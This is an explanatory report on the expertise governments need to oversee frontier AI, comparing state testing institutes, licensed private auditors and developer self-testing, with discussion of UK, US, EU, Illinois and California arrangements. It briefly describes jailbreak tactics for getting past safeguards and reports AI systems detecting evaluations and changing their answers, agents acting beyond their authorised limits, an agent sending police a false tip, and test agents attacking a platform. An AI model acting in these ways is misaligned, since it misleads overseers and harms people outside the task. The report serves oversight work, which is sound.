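# The expertise governments need to oversee frontier AI: evaluation, red teaming, incident response and watermarking

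## What public oversight of general-purpose AI involves

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. For example, the model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT can draft a letter, find a fault in a program, answer a question about chemistry and, if connected to a browser and a payment card, buy groceries. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models. A model's developer is the company that trains it and first makes it available.

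Governments that oversee general-purpose AI models need technical staff as well as lawyers to determine what the models can do, how well safeguards against misuse work, what has already gone wrong and whether developers obey the law. *Position* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) compares policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the state of the research. It concludes that governments need technical staff when they set priorities, turn policy into rules precise enough to apply, and check that developers comply. It also finds that several of the rules relied on techniques that did not yet exist or were only partly developed.

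### Why a model is harder to inspect than a car or a drug

In November 2026 the Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, compared AI testing to the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety agency. The agency crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, publishes the measurements and sets national standards. These tests work because everyone knows beforehand what a car is for and roughly how it fails. Its designers specified the brakes and crumple zones, and a wall is a reasonable substitute for most of what a car will hit.

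Developers don't specify a general-purpose model's abilities in advance. They choose the data, computing power and training method, then test the finished model to see what it can do. Some abilities turn up months later, when a user finds a better way to prompt the model or connects it to a new tool. Lawmakers have had to work around this uncertainty. Under the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law, a model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its developer must then evaluate it, attack it in tests and report serious incidents. A developer can calculate the amount of computation before testing the model, but it is only a rough guide to the model's abilities.

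The range of uses also makes general-purpose AI harder to oversee. A drug company seeks approval for a named condition at a named dose, and researchers can design a trial around that. Doctors do prescribe drugs for other purposes, so the difference is one of degree, but a general-purpose model has no specified use at all. Its ability to find a weakness in a bank's software is equally useful to the bank and to a thief.

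The developer also holds the model and most of the evidence. A road-safety agency can buy a car and take it apart. An agency can buy access to a released chatbot, but the model still runs on the developer's computers, where the developer can change it overnight. Only the developer has the unreleased versions and the logs of what users do. Reuel and colleagues add that outsiders had no method of verifying that a company was training a large model, and that developers often do not disclose their training data. Open-weight models are the exception because anyone can download their files, so an agency can test them without permission. NIST, the US measurement agency, records that the US government's testing body evaluated one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

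Drug regulators also depend on the manufacturer, since they mostly review trials that it ran or paid for. But the law keeps a drug off the market until the manufacturer hands over the data. In the US, AI developers share their models with the government by voluntary agreement.

### The four tasks

**Capability evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do, usually using a set of tasks with defined scoring. For example, a tester might count how many of a hundred flights an AI agent (a model that plans and carries out many steps using software tools) books correctly. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that a tester who looks only at the final booking can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. Poor prompting can also produce a low score that understates the model's ability. Evaluators therefore put much of their work into elicitation,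 which means getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training.

The results can inform a decision on whether a model needs stronger protection before release, or whether a government department should buy it. The US testing body has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation at that stage. Methods are still unsettled. Reuel and colleagues complained in 2024 that governments demanded evaluations without any clear account of how to do them comprehensively and reliably, and in November 2026 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) was still a request for comments on a draft. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI; "uplift" is the extra help that a model gives a person beyond what he or she could manage without it.)

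**Red teaming**, also called adversarial testing, is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring. For example, a tester might ask a chatbot to forge a doctor's note. If it refuses, the tester might ask for the same note as a prop in a play, ask in another language, or split the request into ten harmless-looking parts. If any of these works, the developer needs to fix the gap, which is a reason to delay the release.

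The EU AI Act treats adversarial testing as part of model evaluation, but testing a model's safeguards requires a different set-up from measuring its dangerous abilities. Evaluators can measure those abilities better when the safeguards don't interfere, and according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply the US government with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. To test the safeguards themselves, evaluators need them switched on, as they will be for the public. A decision about release needs both results, because a model with dangerous knowledge may be fit to release if its safeguards are strong, and a model with weak safeguards may be fit to release if it has no knowledge useful to a criminal.

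**Incident reporting and response** begins after an incident, in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits, or a near miss, in which it could have done so but did not. The Associated Press mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Reporting means formally notifying a public authority. Response means detecting, containing, investigating and recovering from the event, and it informs decisions on whether to shut the system down, whom to warn and when to let the system run again.

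Definitions of an AI incident differ. Reuel and colleagues describe incidents as failures or misuse that led to real-world harm, which includes a malicious deepfake but not a narrowly averted accident. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced agents, centred on "control incidents". As The Vanguard USA reports in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the term covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise the operator's controls. This definition doesn't require harm, and it excludes cases where an agent follows a criminal's orders, however much damage results. A government that collected reports under only one of these definitions would miss a good share of the events the other covers.

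**Checking watermarks** means testing text, images, sound or video for a signal that a developer places in AI-made content and that a matching detector can find. Many files also carry provenance metadata, a signed record of how someone made and changed them. If a photograph of a flooded town centre spreads on the morning of an election, an official can run a detector over it and look for the signed record. A positive result is good evidence that the picture came from a particular company's tool, but a negative result is weak evidence of anything, because the photograph may be real, somebody may have removed the mark, or the tool may never have added one. The check can help an authority decide whether to tell the public that the picture is AI-made. If the authority takes its samples directly from the tool, the check can also help it decide whether the developer obeys a law on marking.

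Each task also needs an institution that can obtain the material, keep it secure, buy what it doesn't have in-house and decide what to make public.

| Task | Question asked | Technical skills | Institutional skills | Law or programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What can the model do at its best? | Task design, elicitation, statistics, subject knowledge (for example virology or network security) | Access before release; secure premises for models without safeguards; purchase of computing time; rules on publishing hazardous results | US testing agreements with developers (voluntary) |
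| Red teaming | Can a determined user get past the safeguards? | Attack design, software security, knowledge of how criminals work | Legal cover for testers; contracts with outside specialists; secrecy until the developer has fixed the flaw | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
| Incident reporting and response | What happened, and is it still going on? | Log analysis, digital forensics, containment of running systems | Power to require notice and preserve evidence; confidential handling; emergency contracts; public warnings | US key practices of October 2026 (voluntary) |
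| Checking watermarks | Did an AI system make this, and did its developer mark it? | Signal detection, error rates, file forensics, digital signatures | Power to obtain detectors; safe storage of detection keys; purchase of test samples; publication of findings | EU AI Act, Article 50 |

Public oversight can depend heavily on whether institutions publish their work. The US testing body still issues guidance, but in August 2026 Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to the Associated Press. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that same month but had still not released the text in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Even if the work behind such documents is excellent, a hospital choosing a model or a regulator in another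 country cannot use it while the documents remain unpublished.

### Testing institutes and regulators

A testing institute tests models and reports the results to ministers, other agencies and the developer, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a model or hold back a release. A regulator applies the law to companies. It can demand information, order changes and impose fines, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. One body can do both jobs, as the road-safety agency does for cars, and a regulator without a laboratory can buy or borrow the testing. When a government announces that it has tested a model, it matters which kind of body did the testing, because if an institute found something alarming, the next step is up to the developer or another part of the state.

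The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is one such institute, a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with no regulatory powers. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, with a new emphasis on security. Its staff test leading models before and after release, brief policymakers in the UK and allied governments, and fund outside research. They have also released Inspect, their evaluation software, for anyone to use. Their research covers more than the word "security" suggests, including whether models behave as intended, whether people could keep control of one that did not, and how AI systems might sway people's views.

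The US testing body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described that change as a pivot away from "safety". ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's statement at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's remit, which is to be industry's main point of contact for testing, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations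 of abilities that may threaten national security, especially in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. Its staff also assess foreign models and represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The centre therefore tests the products of an industry whose interests it must also defend. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

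The latest name comes from Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to Tom's Hardware in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the order directs the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" as far as the law permits. NASA now cites the order at the top of an explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). Existing legal definitions stand for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*. The new usage can mislead, because researchers have long reserved "superintelligence" for a system that would outdo people at every mental task. The "SI agents" in an American guideline are what British and European officials call AI agents.

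The EU AI Office is a regulator that the European Commission created by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the AI Act came into force. The decision gave it a key role in investigations, testing and enforcement (European Commission, 2024). OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes it as the sole authority that supervises providers of general-purpose models across the EU, with the power to request evaluations, issue warnings and impose fines. Its staff also lead the drafting of the code of practice for developers, work with European standards bodies, commission safety research and help to promote the use of AI in Europe. Just over 40 of its more than 140 staff work in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

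How these bodies should share the work with private testers is an open question, most visibly in the US. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, have promoted independent evaluation firms, although the companies can limit those firms' access and stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government testing would then play.

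Some people want the state to test AI models itself, because officials who cannot check a developer's claims have to take them on trust. Others want private auditors to do the testing under state supervision, much as accountants audit company books. A third group would leave the testing to developers, who know their models best, and have the state require them to disclose what they find.

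## The case for governments testing models themselves

People who want the state to test AI models rarely want it to do all the testing. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked at how nine inspection regimes, nearly all American, divide the work between officials and private firms. Officials do more of it themselves when an accident could hurt many bystanders, the risk is poorly understood, a company's claims are expensive to check, or the evidence is sensitive. In aviation, they help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private parties collect and judge the evidence, and officials check those parties.

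Stein and colleagues propose that officials take a direct part in the most intrusive model tests, in which testers examine a model's inner workings or build special tools around it to look for severe dangers. They would leave standard question sets, and reviews of a company's management and security, mostly to private firms. Their study provides precedents for public testing by recording who inspects what, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't measure whether public inspectors do the job better.

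### What the state brings to a test

A test of whether a model helps attackers depends on a theory of how attacks happen. Suppose a criminal gang writes good malicious software but always gets stuck once inside a company's network. A model that helps the gang move through the network would be more dangerous than one that improves its software, and a test of coding tasks would miss that danger. Police and intelligence officers are more likely than anyone else to know where the gang gets stuck.

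*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's review of its first year, calls this work risk modelling and notes that it often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. This is the only benefit the paper lists that it attributes only to state testers. According to *Our Research Agenda*, the institute develops cyberattack scenarios with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, and crime scenarios with the Home Office and the police.

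Outsiders cannot check secret tests, and the institute's research agenda gives no details of its work on the misuse of science. Governments can share secrets with private firms, as defence ministries do with their contractors. So although officials need to help design some of the tests because these draw on classified knowledge, they could pay someone else to run them.

Another argument is that the state has no model to sell. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," said Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded UK AISI, in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's staff add that an independent tester has no conflict of interest in choosing which risks to test for. A developer could run every test honestly and still leave out awkward subjects. For example, a company that sells a chatbot has little to gain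 from finding out how well the chatbot changes people's political opinions. UK AISI ran a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, according to its then director, Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*.

But the staff say that every independent tester has this advantage, including private ones. The state also has commercial interests. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) records that the UK Budget of October 2026 gave the institute another £120 million and gave £140 million to a unit that backs promising British AI companies. A government that backs AI companies isn't disinterested, although it has much less at stake in any one model than the developer does.

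A public team can also compare rival developers. Each developer can test its own unreleased models and any that its competitors have released, but a competitor is unlikely to give it an unreleased model with the safeguards switched off. UK AISI has agreements with several developers and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Its staff also periodically run automated tests on publicly available systems to get a baseline for new ones. Ministers can then see trends as well as individual scores. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, for instance, officials reported that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

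The comparison is only fair if the testers try equally hard with each model. If they spend three weeks finding the best prompts for one model and three days on another, the difference in results will partly reflect the difference in effort. The institute's staff say that how much effort to spend on each model is a key question they have not settled.

### Knowing how to read a test

I think the argument that matters most for staffing is that officials who have never run a test will struggle to judge somebody else's.

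*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls information the "lifeblood" of effective governance and lists several ways for regulators to get it: voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits by the regulator or a third party, and protection for whistleblowers. All of these produce claims that officials have to assess. The paper warns that if companies understand the subject much better than officials do, enforcement weakens and the regulator may end up serving the industry it oversees. Several of the paper's authors worked for AI developers, including Jade Leung, who was then at OpenAI and later became UK AISI's chief technology officer.

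If a model is reported to have solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks, an experienced tester would want to know whether it failed the other 88 or refused to try them. If the developer left the trained refusals in place, the score is poor evidence of what an attacker could get the model to do by breaking them. The tester would also ask what tools the model had, and whether anyone had adjusted the prompts on the same 100 tasks, which inflates the score. If another AI model marked the answers, somebody should have compared its marks with an expert's. UK AISI's staff discuss all of these problems in their early lessons. An official could learn them as a checklist, but it takes practice to tell which would change a particular result.

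Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, accepts that much of the most advanced evaluation will always happen inside the companies. He still thinks governments need their own evaluation practice, covering each step from a model's abilities to actual harm, before they can audit the companies effectively.

Drug regulators are a counterexample because they rely mostly on manufacturers' trials, but they employ many specialists to judge the results. Stein and colleagues found that technical specialists make up more than 70% of the auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. They also found that in several industries, including aviation, officials learned from years of access to company information, wrote more standard guidelines, and over time let private auditors take over some of the work. Governments' own testing may therefore matter most while the methods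 are unsettled, as they are now.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper about policing, argues that evaluation skills are too scarce to reproduce in every police force and should be concentrated in a single expert body. It concedes the risk that this body could become the only one able to check its own evaluations.

### How UK AISI works

UK AISI's research on specific risks covers cyber misuse, the misuse of science, other crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society and AI's influence on people. Other researchers there work on methods used across these areas, such as statistics and ways of getting the best performance from a model. The cyber researchers have built more than 80 automated tests, and they pair security experts with AI specialists to see what a skilled attacker could get a model to do. To assess the risk that a model might copy itself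 across the internet, their colleagues identified the smaller abilities this would require and wrote 50 tasks to cover them.

The staff try to finish designing a test before the model arrives. They write down the tasks, the scoring and the form of the report, and have them reviewed, so that a rushed release doesn't lead to rushed methods. Testing then goes through up to three tiers:

| Tier | What the testers do | When they do it | Time |
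|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | At the start | 1–2 weeks, including checks and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored prompting, new attacks, some work by experts | If the light tests suggest a relevant jump in ability | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes trials with human volunteers | If the jump is large or the earlier findings are worrying | Several weeks |

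The staff described these tiers as an ideal they were still working towards. The system saves money, but if the light tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody runs the better ones.

Much of this work runs on Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software. Testers use it to give a model tasks and tools, hold multi-turn conversations with it and grade its answers, using another model as the grader if necessary. Universities and developers can use the same software to repeat published tests and see how the scoring works. Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and its companion tools. This partly answers the worry about a single expert body, although outsiders still cannot repeat the tests that the institute keeps secret.

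Developers run many similar tests themselves, but some duplication is useful because repeating a measurement is a good way to catch a mistake. The staff also say they choose subjects where government has special expertise and where they won't repeat work done elsewhere. They ask developers for their internal results and for advice on getting the best from a model. This saves time, but both sets of tests may then miss the same problems, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

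The findings go to developers and to government. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the institute, told the New York Times that developers try to fix the weaknesses his team finds and then report back. In May 2026, Leung was advising the prime minister on AI as well as running the institute's technical work. Beaumont describes briefings and exercises with national security officials. The directors can also write to the prime minister publicly, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (November 2026).

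### False reassurance and missing powers

People may believe that a model is safe because a government has tested it. Anderljung and colleagues warn that shallow audits can give false assurance, and UK AISI's staff say that the science is too young for their tests to act as certificates. They add that they have a long way to go before they can claim to find the most that a model can do. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* is less careful, offering an authoritative picture of what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do". Tests can establish only what a model can do, because a model that fails a task in testing may still be capable of it.

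Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites research in which frontier models detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy and adjusted their answers. This undermines private and company tests just as much, but a government's mistaken finding that a model is safe could do more damage if other bodies rely on it.

A further objection is that the institute has no regulatory powers. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on developers' goodwill even to see an unreleased model. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*, but that promise does not itself give the institute any regulatory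 powers.

Supporters can reply that a government can act on bad test results even without authority over the developer. Late in 2026 UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found a marked jump in its hacking ability. The prime minister saw the findings before they were published, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The NCSC told organisations to review their defences urgently and to disconnect any system that didn't need to be online. But the model had already been on sale for two weeks when the findings were published. OpenAI said the released version had stricter safeguards than the tested one. If those safeguards had been weak, the public would have been warned late.

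### What a government has to pay for

A government that accepts this case needs permanent technical staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US might need hundreds of people, with up to a dozen working on a single threat. They scaled the staff numbers of other inspectorates to the American AI industry, which was worth $25 billion in 2024, and call the result a rough first estimate. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Temporary teams would not be enough, because tests become obsolete. The institute's experts had planned to use one test for several months, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in little over five hours.

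The staff need **computing resources** to run models many times and to train them further for tests. UK AISI says it has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The Star reports that the American centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) objects that most governments struggle to build and keep such expertise, and to update it fast enough. Caputo suggests automating more of the tests to reduce the cost, but UK AISI's staff warn against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

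Testers also need secure facilities because they handle unreleased models, company secrets and methods for removing safeguards, and because their own experiments may make a model more dangerous. UK AISI limits each group of staff to the information it needs, hires people to attack its systems to find weaknesses, and gives every main developer and every pre-release test a code name.

Finally, testers need **early access** to more than the public chatbot. UK AISI's staff ask for the version that the developer plans to release and another without trained refusals. They also ask to be able to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. They want guarantees that the developer won't log their questions, since it could use them to prepare a model for the tests. All three tiers together can take more than a month, which a developer close to release may be unwilling to give. The staff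 have considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but don't yet know how similar it would have to be.

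## The case for private auditors under public supervision

A government that can't build a large testing team could license private firms to audit AI developers and keep a smaller staff to supervise those firms. Supporters expect private firms to hire specialists and replace outdated tests faster than a ministry can. Ball (2025) also argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that several private bodies should compete, because competition would help uncover better ways to oversee AI companies.

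Auditors can also examine evidence that developers have good reasons to keep secret, such as a full description of a chatbot's filters, which would help people get past them. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already share secrets under strict contracts with accountants and with security specialists hired to break into their systems. An accountant reads the confidential records and publishes an opinion that outsiders can use. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in a bigger market for audits.

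### How licensed auditors would work

Ball took much of his scheme from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield and Clark want the state to license several private regulators. Every company in the field would have to choose one but could switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. Ball would instead let developers decide whether to join.

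In Ball's version, a government commission would grant the licences. Its members could include the director of NIST and appointees of Congress and the president. The commission would check that applicants were competent and independent of the industry, but would have no broad power to write rules. Each licensed body would publish safety and security standards, audit its developers once a year and certify those that met the standards.

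A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models. If a thief used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the thief, but could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would still be liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if an unreleased model escaped from a test and defrauded people.

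Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't compensate victims of telephone fraud. Unless certified developers are protected from lawsuits, he argues, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first safety standards, one case at a time. But with that protection in place, a fraud victim who can't find the thief may have no one to sue. Ball suggests some weaker versions, such as protection only for damage below $500 million, or a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. The presumption would still let a court examine whether the auditor should have granted the certificate. Ball accepts that some developers might not join in return for weaker protection.

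Competition between auditors also creates a problem, because a developer may choose the one that is easiest to satisfy. Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent auditor's licence, and every developer that the auditor had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. This would give a careful developer a reason to avoid a lax auditor with careless clients. But there are so few frontier developers that one decision could expose half of them to lawsuits, and they would lobby hard against it. The commission would also have to notice the leniency, and in Ball's example it acts only after a model has caused major harm.

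Auditors may also be lenient because the companies they audit pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that even if a contract forbids payment by result, an auditor that hopes for more work has a reason to please the client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audits only frontier developers could hardly stay below such a limit, because there are so few of them. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and the supervisor could assign the auditors. The paper doesn't settle on a design, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

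Many people who know enough to audit a frontier developer also own shares in one. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but letting other specialists take part if they disclose their holdings. A ban on all shareholders might leave too few qualified people.

### How much an audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, so that people who read an audit know how far to trust it.

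| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, with some filters switched off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to find; gaps between documents and practice; anything the developer hides |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
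| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model and its inner workings; major decisions as managers make them | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Computer hardware and tamper-evident logs, through several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

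The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible. Its cost figures are rough estimates.

A level 1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That would be weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could get from the model in three months. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and checks records to see whether managers followed their release procedure, but still assumes that the developer isn't actively deceiving anyone. A government that wants protection against a dishonest developer therefore needs the two levels that were not yet practical.

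The paper also calls for auditors to examine the whole company, because a developer runs many models and versions at once. An auditor could correctly find that the public chatbot is well protected but miss an internal model with weaker controls and wider permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking part in a test, not serving the public, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR later investigated the incident.

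Audits also go out of date. If a developer connects its chatbot to users' email a week after an audit, the auditor's findings about misuse may no longer hold. The paper therefore proposes that each certificate name the version and settings it covers, and lapse when they change materially. Auditors would review matters that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, do another review after a release or a serious incident, and monitor the running system automatically. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

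### The Illinois and California laws

Illinois has made audits compulsory through SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, legislators modelled it on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires audits. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

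The signed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

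The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to showing that their processes work as intended. But the law doesn't require the auditor to test a model, and a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

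Illinois doesn't license auditors either. The developer chooses one with "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with knowledge of frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary material, but the developer can require auditors to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

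State officials see less than the auditor. The developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send the same version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still remove trade secrets and details that affect security. The section on public records mentions unredacted reports held by the state, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. However, the audit section gives officials no clear right to demand one.

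The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that must be audited, and up to $3 million for each later one. The law sets no penalty for a careless auditor and no procedure for checking an auditor's work. It does make large developers pay the agency's costs of administering the law, which could help fund the specialists needed for such checks.

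California has instead started with a way to approve auditors, but no duty to use them. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed two bills together in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations", which have proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must act by 1 January 2028 on how to select and regulate these organizations. It must also convene working groups to help identify standards. Approved organizations will later have to report to the agency and the legislature every year.

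The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls the framework voluntary. An early draft gave developers a strong reason to take part. If a certified model injured somebody, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, much as in the weaker version of Ball's scheme. The summary of the final law contains no such presumption, so developers will need another reason to take part, such as customers who prefer an approved model.

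A committee analysis for the California Assembly, written before the last amendments, distinguished an audit of compliance with state law from an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". Illinois requires only the compliance audit. A developer could hire a California-approved body for that audit, but Illinois doesn't require this.

Two developers have promised closer scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators who work in the building could watch managers make a release decision, whereas an annual auditor must reconstruct it from records. But a voluntary pledge gives the state no right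 to see what the evaluators find. To reach level 3 in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the evaluators would need authority to examine any system or decision and pay from a source other than the developer, and an oversight body would have to receive their full reports.

### Auditors in other industries

Private checking has failed badly in other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other. An outside auditor would be more independent than those employees, but would still need supervisors who understood the product.

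The closest parallel is financial auditing. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects a selection of their audits and can bar firms from auditing those companies. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the board has to use inspections to counter the resulting conflict of interest.

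*Frontier AI Auditing* cites research which found that financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Illinois has adopted this rule, which costs almost nothing. It has not set up anything like the AI counterpart to the PCAOB that the paper recommends, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government would approve.

### The expertise the state still needs

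With private auditors, officials would run fewer tests, but they would still have to set standards, repeat a sample of the audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors.

**Setting standards** means deciding what evidence an auditor must collect and what counts as a pass. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough. A non-profit could draft them, but the officials who approve them need to recognise when a test is too easy or measures the wrong thing. They also need security specialists to judge whether a developer's limits on access protect real secrets or merely obstruct the auditor.

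**Re-testing a sample** of audits is the most direct way to catch a lenient auditor before anyone is harmed. Officials could pick some audits at random and others because of warning signs, such as an auditor that never finds a fault or a developer that has just changed auditors. They would then repeat the tests on the same version of the model, with the same tools and settings. This requires experienced evaluators, computing time and legal access to the model. It also requires statisticians, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a different score doesn't prove that the auditor was careless. The developer would have to keep the tested version. The audit section of the Illinois law requires developers to keep the report, but doesn't mention the model.

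**Withdrawing accreditation** requires investigators who can read an auditor's working papers, and lawyers who can prove negligence if the auditor appeals. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a ban on taking new clients, would help because officials could use them without disrupting every developer the auditor serves. The state also needs enough qualified auditors to replace the one it removes. A supervisor with only two competent firms to choose from would find it very hard to dismiss either. When Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, the world's five largest accounting firms became four. *Frontier AI Auditing* advises governments to watch the number of qualified auditors and, if it is too low, to pay for training or encourage new firms.

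## The case for developer testing with disclosure to the state

A government with no testing team, and too few qualified auditors to license, can still require developers to test their own models and report the results truthfully. Supporters argue that developers know their models best, because their engineers chose the training data, have used the model for months before its release and can examine it during training. An outside tester may get a few weeks with a nearly finished version.

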